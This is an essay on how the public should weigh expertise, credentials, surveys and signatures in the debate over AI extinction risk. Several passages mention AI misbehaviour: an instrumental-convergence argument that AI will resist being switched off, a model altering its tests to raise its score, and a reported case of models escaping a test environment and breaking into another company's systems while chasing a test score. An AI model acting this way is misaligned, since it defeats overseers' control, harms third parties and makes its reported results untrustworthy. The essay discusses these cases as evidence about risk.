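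Another excuse is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. Some computer scientists say they know how language models work, and that the models can't be dangerous because they only predict the next word. That roughly describes the first stage of training, but it doesn't establish what abilities or goals a network acquires while learning to predict. Ballantyne suggests that people who think their evidence is decisive should ask themselves why the experts are still arguing.

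Ballantyne expects that experts who confidently judge questions outside their field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with an air gun, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the new task was very similar to the old one. When tasks differ more, people often fail to apply what they know. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed on one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. Ballantyne compares the confident expert to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz. We would want to hear the pianist play some bebop before believing the claim.

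Computer scientists most often need to show that they have relevant knowledge when they make economic forecasts. They may know that a model can do a task without knowing whether employers will use it, whether customers will accept it or whether cheaper work will increase demand. This is how Hinton went wrong about radiologists. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed a prediction that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade. Narayanan praised Mitchell's historical examples of overconfident AI experts and endorsed her question about whether AI experts were the right people to make such predictions.

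Non-specialists have also made claims about AI that fall outside their expertise. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs came to present AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. He called their expertise in other fields undeniable and their knowledge of AI questionable. That criticism is fair for anything they said about how AI systems worked. It is weaker for claims about how states behave in an arms race, because AI researchers may have known no more about that than they did.

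Ballantyne recommends either learning the missing field or retreating to a narrower question. He also allows people to make conditional claims. A virologist can say that *if* a model can diagnose a failed cell culture from a photograph, beginners will get further, and leave it to others to find out whether models can do that. Making claims conditional in this way would improve many public statements about AI risk, and the people making them would give up very little.

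Ballantyne accepts that most important questions still need someone to cross into another field, but he suggests that people should never trespass alone. A colleague from the other field can test their answers. Choosing that colleague takes some judgement, because an outsider may not know which specialists hold eccentric views. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Collins lost something close to this sense when he stopped attending physicists' conferences.

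A more basic objection is that society might be better off with some trespassing. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* rightly argues that Ballantyne relies on anecdotes and never shows that trespassing does more harm than good. Ballantyne shows that trespassers often have poor grounds for confidence, but a poorly grounded opinion can still make specialists look at something they had ignored. Some of the early warnings about advanced AI came from such outsiders. That is a good reason to let outsiders raise questions, though it gives much less support for believing their answers.

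### Do AI experts know the arguments about AI risk?

AI safety is a specialism that many AI researchers have never studied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to measure how well AI experts knew the subject and whether their knowledge of it correlated with their opinions. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

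Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship funded the study and supplied most of the safety researchers in it.

One of the terms he asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system built to win at chess and a system built to cure cancer would both fail if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to avoid it. More money or computing power would also help with either goal. People who fear a loss of control rely on this idea because it means an AI could become dangerous without hating anyone.

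Only 21% of respondents knew the term fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. Field's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the term, but his detailed results show that more had. Many more respondents, 47%, claimed to know the alignment problem fairly well or well.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field also asked about empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. Most people in machine learning do this routinely, yet 43% of his respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, far more than knew the technical term for one of the main reasons to expect this.

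People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of respondents were familiar with the term, so the 15% represents only three or four people.

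Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But people may have read the literature because they were already worried, and worry may also explain why some AI Impacts respondents had thought more about the risk than others. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are presumably more likely than others to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The correlation between knowing the safety literature and worrying about AI can't show whether the literature is sound, or whether sceptics would change their minds if they read it.

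He did test whether a short reading would change people's opinions. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics merely lack information, but reading a passage for less than five minutes is very different from learning a field. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

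Field also concluded that AI experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain answers are correlated. For instance, people who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think the risks are overstated. But the same correlations would appear if opinions were spread evenly from unworried to very worried, with no camps.

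### Three ways to average the same answers

The survey also illustrates how much the mix of specialists matters. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

| Group | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1.57 |
| Academic researchers | 3.27 |
| Industry researchers and engineers | 3.57 |
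| Whole sample | 3.13 |

The whole-sample mean is slightly on the side of "overstated". Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, so it mostly reflects their views. If each group counts equally, the mean becomes

(1.57 + 3.27 + 3.57) / 3 = 2.80,

which is slightly on the other side. Someone could truthfully use the same answers to report that AI experts lean towards thinking the risks overstated, or that they lean against it.

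Weighting the three groups equally gives a third of the weight to the safety group, which Field's percentages and averages imply had only seven or eight members. If one of seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen to 2.14 and the equally weighted mean to 2.99, almost exactly neutral. The same change would have moved the whole-sample mean by about 0.05.

The whole-sample mean has no special authority either, because its weights depend on whom Field emailed and who replied. A third choice is to weight people by what they know about the question. A reader might give extra weight to people who have run experiments, most of whom work on safety, when the question is whether training could produce a model that hides its aims. Safety researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting whether companies would deploy such a model anyway.

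The groups agreed more than the averages suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers give a danger too much attention and that engineers should still give it some.

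### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, proposed that the people least uncertain about a technology are those who use or promote it without producing the knowledge about it. The people who produce that knowledge are closer to the technology but fairly uncertain, since they have seen the failed tests and the convenient assumptions. Uncertainty is highest among people who distrust the institutions behind the technology or favour a rival to it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users and promoters sit in the trough.

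MacKenzie's curve is a rough summary of several pieces of research and was not plotted from measurements. Applied to AI, it predicts that an engineer who has watched training runs fail will be less certain than an executive or investor who sees the finished product. It should also apply to warnings, since a researcher who makes a model behave deceptively in an experiment knows how artificial the set-up was, while a campaigner who cites the result may not. O'Donovan and colleagues think their London survey fits the pattern, though they did not compare how certain people were at different distances from the work.

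Myanna Lahsen found problems with the certainty trough when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Producers were hard to separate from users, because many groups contribute to a climate model and each relies on parts that others built. The modellers were also sometimes worse than the users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. AI development has a similar division of labour, and even after a year of work on a model, a team may miss faults that an outside tester finds quickly.

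Lahsen's point about producers and users matters even more for a claim with five parts. An interpretability researcher produces knowledge about what happens inside a model but uses other people's work on chip supply or regulation. If MacKenzie is right, the researcher will tend to be careful about interpretability and too sure about the rest. The same would apply to an economist who has spent years studying labour markets and takes a chart of AI progress at face value.

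### Who chooses which work

People's opinions about AI also affect which jobs they take. Capability work, which aims to make AI more powerful, attracts people who think it will do good, or who at least don't expect disaster, while safety work attracts people who think disaster is a serious possibility. The two groups would therefore disagree even if neither learned anything on the job.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new graduates think the danger is high and 800 think it is low. Of the worried graduates, 20% go into safety work and 10% into capability work. Of the others, 1% go into safety and 20% into capability.

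| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| Capability work | 20 | 160 | 11% |

On their first day at work, 83% of the safety researchers and 11% of the capability researchers think the danger is high. This difference exists before either group has learned anything from the work. A journalist who surveyed both groups might wrongly conclude that people who study safety discover how dangerous AI is, or that people who build AI discover how safe it is.

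Either group could still be right despite this selection. Doctors who specialise in infectious disease probably worried about infections more than their classmates did, and they still know more about them. But because of selection, we can't count 40 worried safety researchers as 40 independent pieces of evidence for the danger, or 160 unworried engineers as 160 independent pieces of evidence against it. The opinions of people who changed their minds after starting work are more informative, as long as we hear about changes in both directions.

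### Pay, equity and grants

Once people are in a job, money gives them a reason to keep the opinions that led them to it. Frontier labs often pay researchers partly in company shares or rights to shares, which could lose much of their value if governments slowed AI development because they thought it was dangerous. A researcher who is relying on those shares to pay for a house has a reason to find the arguments for danger unconvincing, and may not notice the influence.

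Safety researchers outside the AI companies usually earn less, but their jobs can depend more directly on believing that the risk is serious. A donor who funds work on catastrophic risk will probably stop paying a researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible. Because so much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a researcher who loses one donor may have few others to ask. Safety staff at frontier labs have mixed incentives, since their teams exist because people take the danger seriously, but their equity gains value if the company grows quickly.

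Academics who own no shares have an interest too. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly before the recent boom. Many admitted they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to persuade investors and secure funds. They also complained that hype harmed their research by leading people to expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver. If specialists exaggerate in grant applications, they probably also exaggerate when talking to journalists.

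In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Equity might have influenced them, unworried people might have chosen company jobs, or working in a company might have taught them that the systems are easier to control than outsiders think. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Asking people for their views before they took a job and again two years later would at least show how much of the gap was there from the start.

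In Field's data as well, respondents who wanted AGI were more likely to believe it could be controlled. Those who thought we should build it soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (mean 3.4 out of 5), while those who thought we should never build it disagreed (mean 1.8). Believing you can control a technology is a sensible reason to want it, but people can also persuade themselves that they can control something because they want it, and both would produce the same survey answers.

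Statements against the speaker's interest deserve some extra weight. An engineer who owns valuable shares in a company has something to lose by saying that its models are dangerous, and so does a safety researcher who publishes evidence that a feared problem is minor. But a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful may also be advertising it.

Conflicts of interest matter least when outsiders can repeat the work. If an engineer who owns shares in an AI company reports that its model altered its tests to get a better score, other researchers with access to the model can repeat the experiment. They can't test the engineer's promise that the company would never release an unsafe model in the same way, so the shares are a good reason to ask for more evidence.

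## Arguments from credentials in the public debate on AI risk

Most people cannot repeat an AI company's experiments or follow a technical paper on how models learn, so when they hear that AI may kill everyone, or that the idea is absurd, they mostly have to decide how far to trust the speaker. People in these disputes constantly use two short arguments from credentials, one to dismiss warnings and the other to endorse them.

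### Ignoring outsiders and trusting the eminent

The dismissal runs:

1. Only AI researchers can judge AI risk.
2. This speaker is not an AI researcher.
3. So we can ignore the warning.

In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald quotes an expert poll in which Scott Fahlman, a veteran AI researcher, said he did not want "people with no real knowledge of AI" to get research regulated because of "comic-book fantasies". He added that all but two or three of the real AI experts he knew seemed to agree.

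Expertise in AI is not enough to judge a danger that also depends on virology, security or politics. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that national security specialists, who deal with dangerous risks all the time, were not resigning in large numbers to warn about AI. He also asked who was an expert in choosing between background assumptions, such as whether societies are robust or fragile, a subject in which no university awards a degree.

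If only AI researchers can judge the risk, nobody else can judge it to be small either. This would exclude the opinion of Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, one of the best-known optimists, because he is an engineer and businessman.

Whether the second premise is true depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an outsider can pass on a researcher's finding or point out something that anyone can check. A speaker's lack of credentials is a reason to give less weight to claims they make without evidence.

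The endorsement runs:

1. The most eminent AI researchers are worried.
2. Eminence shows good judgement about this question.
3. So we should worry.

In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Cantrill (2026) complains that in September 2026 the podcaster Ezra Klein repeatedly asked Huang how he could disagree with pioneers such as Hinton. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

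Some of the most eminent researchers are worried. But in AI Impacts' survey, highly cited researchers gave almost the same answers as everyone else, so eminent researchers as a group are not unusually worried. The second premise is harder to defend. The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. Hinton easily meets that condition on how neural networks learn, but nobody has shown that he or anyone else meets it on human extinction. The conclusion is also vague, since it leaves open how much to worry and what to do.

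People on every side of the debate cite the standing of experts who agree with them and dismiss opponents for lacking credentials. For example, people who think the danger is exaggerated cite LeCun's eminence, and AI enthusiasts tell critics of the technology that they aren't computer scientists.

### How much a credential should change your mind

Suppose that 30% of the people who speak publicly about AI risk are sound judges of it. Suppose also that 70% of the sound judges hold a certain credential, such as a doctorate in AI, and 35% of the unsound ones do. Among 1,000 speakers there would be:

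| | Sound judges | Unsound judges | Share who are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the credential | 210 | 245 | 46% |
| Lack it | 90 | 455 | 17% |

A speaker who holds the credential has a 46% chance of being a sound judge, compared with 30% for speakers overall and 17% for those who lack it. The credential is therefore useful evidence, but more than half of its holders are still unsound, and anyone who ignored everyone without it would miss 90 of the 300 sound judges.

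The credential has an even smaller effect on whom to believe. If sound judges were right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time, a speaker with the credential would be right 64% of the time and a speaker without it 55%.

The strength of a credential as evidence of sound judgement about AI risk depends on how much more common it is among sound judges than among unsound ones. Suppose 30% of people are sound judges. If both groups held the credential equally often, 30% of its holders would be sound too, so holding it would not be evidence of better judgement. The same would be true of a very rare prize that one in 10,000 people in each group had won.

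These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on the question. An AI doctorate is probably much more common among people who can explain a failed training run than among people who can't. Nobody knows whether it is also more common among people who are good at judging the chance of extinction.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A listener usually has more to go on than a credential. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence:

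- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can rarely judge technical arguments directly, but Goldman thought they could sometimes learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warned that smooth delivery is weak evidence of expertise, because people can be coached in it.

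Huang said that Hinton's estimate of at least a 10% chance of catastrophe was not based on research. Hinton had already told CNN that such figures were a "wild guess". But Huang had also insisted that there was virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Hinton replied that nobody could calculate the risk from a technology that had never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). A listener with no technical knowledge can see that Huang's objection applies equally to his own confidence.

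Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic to the field. A doctorate in AI therefore shows that other researchers approved of the holder's AI research, and few of them would have asked about catastrophe. Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Canada's parliament that he entered the field already worried about AI risk and hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that nobody was really thinking about the risk, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If he is right, the experts' silence in those years did not mean that they had weighed the risk and judged AI safe.

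To illustrate the role of interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The public can easily find evidence of this kind, but it is less useful for choosing between the two sides on AI risk, because both have conflicts of interest. It can still help people judge individual speakers such as Huang, who sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown.

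Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of who is an expert. Only astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day by looking up. Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do can now be checked in the same way, but forecasts of extinction can't yet be, so a good record shows only that someone understands part of the problem.

Some philosophers doubt that novices can settle a technical question by judging which speakers are reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is sceptical of this approach, though it accepts that novices have little hope of settling the question for themselves. That scepticism may be too pessimistic when one speaker has a clear conflict of interest or a long public record, but it seems about right when two honest professors disagree about what will happen in 2100.

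### Signatures and shared reasoning

Campaigners often rely on agreement among experts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

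One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to publicize how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. It achieved that, and after May 2023 nobody could truthfully say that no serious AI researcher feared human extinction.

The list is much weaker evidence that most researchers share the fear. A survey has a response rate, but nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. This shows that the signatories agreed to sign, but not how much they had thought about the question.

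Soon after the warning appeared, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy. That is a fair question about chief executives, who may gain if their products sound powerful or if new rules keep out competitors. But a commercial motive hardly explains why so many professors with nothing to sell also signed.

A bigger problem is that the signatories may all be relying on the same few arguments. Goldman showed with a short calculation why this matters. Let *H* be the claim that the danger is serious. If two people, X and Y, both believe *H*, the combined strength of this evidence is

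[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)].

The first ratio measures how strongly X's opinion supports the claim, and the second measures how much Y's opinion adds once we know X's. If Y would agree with X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. This holds even if Y is as reliable as X and sometimes disagrees.

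Suppose you start with a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and each researcher is twice as likely to be worried if it is serious as if it isn't. One worried researcher raises the chance to 18%. Ten who reached their views independently would raise it to 99%. If the other nine simply followed the first, it would stay at 18%. Hundreds of independent signatures would practically settle the question, but almost nobody thinks the statement settled it.

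Most signatories probably fall between the two extremes. Goldman accepted that someone adds evidence if they listen to another person's reasons, look hard for flaws and still agree. A professor who spent a month trying to refute the case for AI risk should therefore count for more than one who signed because a colleague asked, but readers of the list can't tell the two apart.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea. A follower could sometimes matter, because a shrewd person's choice to follow one researcher out of many is some evidence that the researcher is good.

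The discount applies just as much to researchers who aren't worried. Fahlman's "real AI experts" presumably learned from similar textbooks and talked mostly to one another.

### One estimate under several names

The press can make one opinion look like several. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026).

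Hinton then told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was echoing an Anthropic scientist. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* attributed the 10% to Coxon and moved the deadline to the end of the decade, which left the figure associated with three people.

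Hinton's agreement had some value because he had been giving estimates of 10% to 20% for some time. But he also told the BBC that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, so he was not offering a second calculation.

His timelines have a similar history. In November he said he used to tell people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but that he was hearing 18 months in Christiano's lectures. He planned to tell European Union leaders about this in Dublin two days later, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Leaders who heard the 18-month figure from a Nobel laureate might not have realised that it came from Christiano.

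A letter to the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, had a better claim to independence. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members asked the society to declare AI an emergency, and almost 200 people have now signed. They were mathematicians, and their main evidence was their first-hand judgement that AI models were working at the level of the best humans in many areas of mathematics.

They inferred from this that the models were probably just as strong in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biology and misinformation. The inference is reasonable for parts of cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails and a model can learn from the result. It is weaker for biology, where experiments take weeks and mathematicians know no more than other people about what can go wrong.

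### Three winners of the same prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement. The Decoder pointed out that LeCun and his employer, Meta, were missing from the signatories, and LeCun has publicly dismissed fears of extinction. Since all three won the same prize for the same work, the prize is no reason to believe one of them over the others.

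Counting them as two against one does not help much either, because they worked closely together for years and learned a great deal from one another. Goldman thought that a novice usually has no good reason to follow a narrow majority, since the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

Hinton and LeCun have mixed records of predicting what AI will do. Hinton was wrong when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. LeCun said on a podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this.

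Hinton's and LeCun's mistakes are reasons for caution about some of their other claims, but they don't show who is right about extinction. Hinton misjudged how an institution would use a technology, so the caution applies to his views on how society would respond to dangerous AI. It also applies when LeCun says what current methods will never do, because he misjudged what a neural network could learn, which is much closer to his own specialism.

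Cantrill uses the radiology case to argue that Hinton and other worried researchers make claims far outside their field, and that experts on each route to catastrophe should be heard. He compares this to air accident investigations, for which the American authorities send a team of specialists in many fields. His preferred model is a report on extinction risk by RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers consulted 11 of the institute's experts, including six on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons. They deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting what AI would be able to do.

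RAND's approach is a good way to find out what abilities an AI would need to kill everyone, but it can't show whether any AI will have them. Cantrill still gives the report considerably more weight than the frontier labs' forecasts, even though RAND's team lacked a specialist by the standard of his own comparison.

### A writer without a degree, and rankings by citation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics often mention that he has no degree. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article on the London survey, nevertheless begins with the title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and attributes it to "one prominent artificial intelligence researcher". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) lists him beside Hinton and Bengio. MacDonald calls Yudkowsky's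 views "objectively fringe".

Yudkowsky has worked at a research institute since 2000, so it is defensible to call him a researcher. He has no doctorate and would not qualify under a definition that required one. But no university offered a degree in alignment when he started, so his lack of a doctorate shows mainly that he did not train in conventional computer science.

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert." In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and arguments on a question and what the leading people think of them. In the strong sense, an expert also knows many of the right answers. Yudkowsky is an expert in the weak sense on AI catastrophe, because he knows the arguments for it as well as anyone and devised many of them. LeCun has a good claim to be the same kind of expert on neural networks. They can't both be right about the danger, and we can't tell which of them is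 from the fact that LeCun has a degree and Yudkowsky doesn't.

MacDonald tried to settle the matter with citation counts. He started with a poll on the website Metafact, in which ten AI specialists answered whether AI was an existential threat. Eight said it was unlikely or extremely unlikely, one said likely and one said near certain. He then looked up how often other researchers had cited each of the ten, as well as Yudkowsky and LeCun, who had not taken part. With LeCun excluded, Yudkowsky ranked eighth of 11, with 1,021 citations.

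Three of the specialists who thought the threat unlikely ranked below him, so anyone who rejects his opinion because of his rank should reject theirs too. The top of the ranking also depends on whom MacDonald chose to add. LeCun, a sceptic with about 294,000 citations, ranks first. If Bengio were added, the top place would go to a worried researcher, whom International Business Times describes as the most-cited living computer scientist by some counts.

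MacDonald quotes several of the answers at length, and they are more informative than the ranking. Yingxu Wang, the most-cited participant, wrote that operating systems constrain professionally designed AI, and that the machines may not access or change that layer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is strong evidence against relying on Wang's safeguard, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

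Roman Yampolskiy, the participant who chose "near certain", argued that explicit commands can't safely control an AI because an AI ordered to "disobey" cannot obey. But a person can't obey that order either, and we don't conclude that people are uncontrollable. A careful reader could find this weakness without knowing his citation count.

### Challenges to the industry's critics

People also cite credentials to dismiss critics who think that companies exaggerate what AI can do. Opponents point out that Gary Marcus trained as a psychologist and that Emily Bender is a linguist. Marcus also founded a machine-learning company, which Uber bought in 2016. Bender works on computational linguistics at the University of Washington and co-wrote the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without understanding them.

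Bender's training is directly relevant to whether a system trained on text can understand language, because that is partly a question for linguists and philosophers. She has no special advantage in predicting how well a model will repair software next year, and neither does a computer scientist who has never tested such a model.

In Cybernetic Forests' *The Computer Science Fetish*, a critic of AI describes how persuasive the label "computer scientist" can be. After a talk at Berkeley, someone who claimed to be a computer scientist at the university's AI laboratory accused the critic online of using outdated language. The critic assumed there was a technical mistake, reviewed the material and hoped for the scientist's approval. They turned out to disagree about whether it makes sense to treat a language model as having intentions. The scientist was relying on an idea from the philosopher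 Daniel Dennett, whose work a computer science degree gives no special authority to interpret.

It is fairer to challenge such critics on what they say than on their credentials. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of left-wing writers who call language models word-guessing programs and treat the question of what AI can do as settled. It criticizes them for not engaging with the technology, and readers can check this criticism by comparing the writers' claims with what the models now do. The criticism would be equally justified if the writers had doctorates in AI.

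### Christiano's warning and a different view

On 9 November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the president of the United States, could stop them.

Christiano's credentials on this subject are about as good as anyone's could be. He helped invent the method of training models from human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) republished the lectures with an introduction by Rob Wiblin, who lists these positions and calls Christiano one of the most calibrated people he has ever met. Calibration can be measured, but Wiblin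 does not give any of Christiano's past forecasts.

Christiano was more careful than Wiblin, who introduced him. He said no quantitative model existed and any number was somebody's subjective opinion. He thought an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped for a much lower chance because they would not do that. Wiblin first mentioned 50% with a similar condition, but later urged people to bring the risk "down from 50%", as if that were the current estimate.

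In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He may have raised these figures since. Still, a listener who took "high risk" to mean a chance above 50% would probably have misunderstood him.

His change of mind is more informative than his job titles. Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He also cited evidence that others can examine. One example is a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which the share that AI did acceptably rose from less than 2% to around 40% in a year. Another is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the models were trying to get a better score on a test.

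Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view the next day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They don't mention Christiano or question anyone's right to speak. They accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless governments and companies change how they run them. In July, Narayanan had told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were studying them, but that he expected AI's effects to take decades.

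The two sides disagree about something that can be tested regardless of anyone's job title. Christiano thinks AI may soon speed up AI research as dramatically as it has sped up mathematics. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Christiano accepts that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, his case will become stronger.

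The argument about slow institutions is convincing for jobs and medicine, where AI has little effect until people adopt it. It is less convincing for a takeover, because a model that breaks into other computers does so without permission. In response, Kapoor and colleagues propose making society more resilient, which would help against such a model if the defences were ready in time.

### Whom journalists call an expert

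Most people hear these arguments through journalists, who choose the speakers and describe them. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles on AI in British news outlets from 2018. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study predates ChatGPT and covers one country, so it can't show whom journalists quote now or in other countries.

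News outlets use the word "expert" loosely, as the coverage of Coxon shows. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, calls him a "rank-and-file staffer" who had been little known before his posts drew more than 100 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents him as one of nine "AI experts", and International Business Times as one of five leading experts.

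Coxon is a good witness to what people at those companies say in private, because he worked there. Hubinger publicly confirmed part of his account, and more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies had signed a petition in July calling for a way to slow development. Coxon's three years of training models are much weaker evidence that he can estimate the chance of extinction. A reporter could make the difference clear by describing him as a former employee relaying his colleagues' fears.

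Labels can also influence whom readers believe before they have heard any arguments. Prospect contrasted "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts rapid progress, with the "Princeton University computer scientists" Narayanan and Kapoor. Both descriptions have some basis, but a writer with the opposite sympathies could have called Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher and Narayanan and Kapoor newsletter writers.

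### The case for credentials

People who ignore credentials still have to choose whom to believe. Without other markers, many will choose whoever sounds most certain or is already famous. Suppose 30% of speakers have good judgment. Because they know how much is unknown, only 30% of them sound certain on television, compared with 60% of the other speakers. Only 18% of the speakers who sound certain would then have good judgment, so trusting confidence would be worse than picking a speaker at random.

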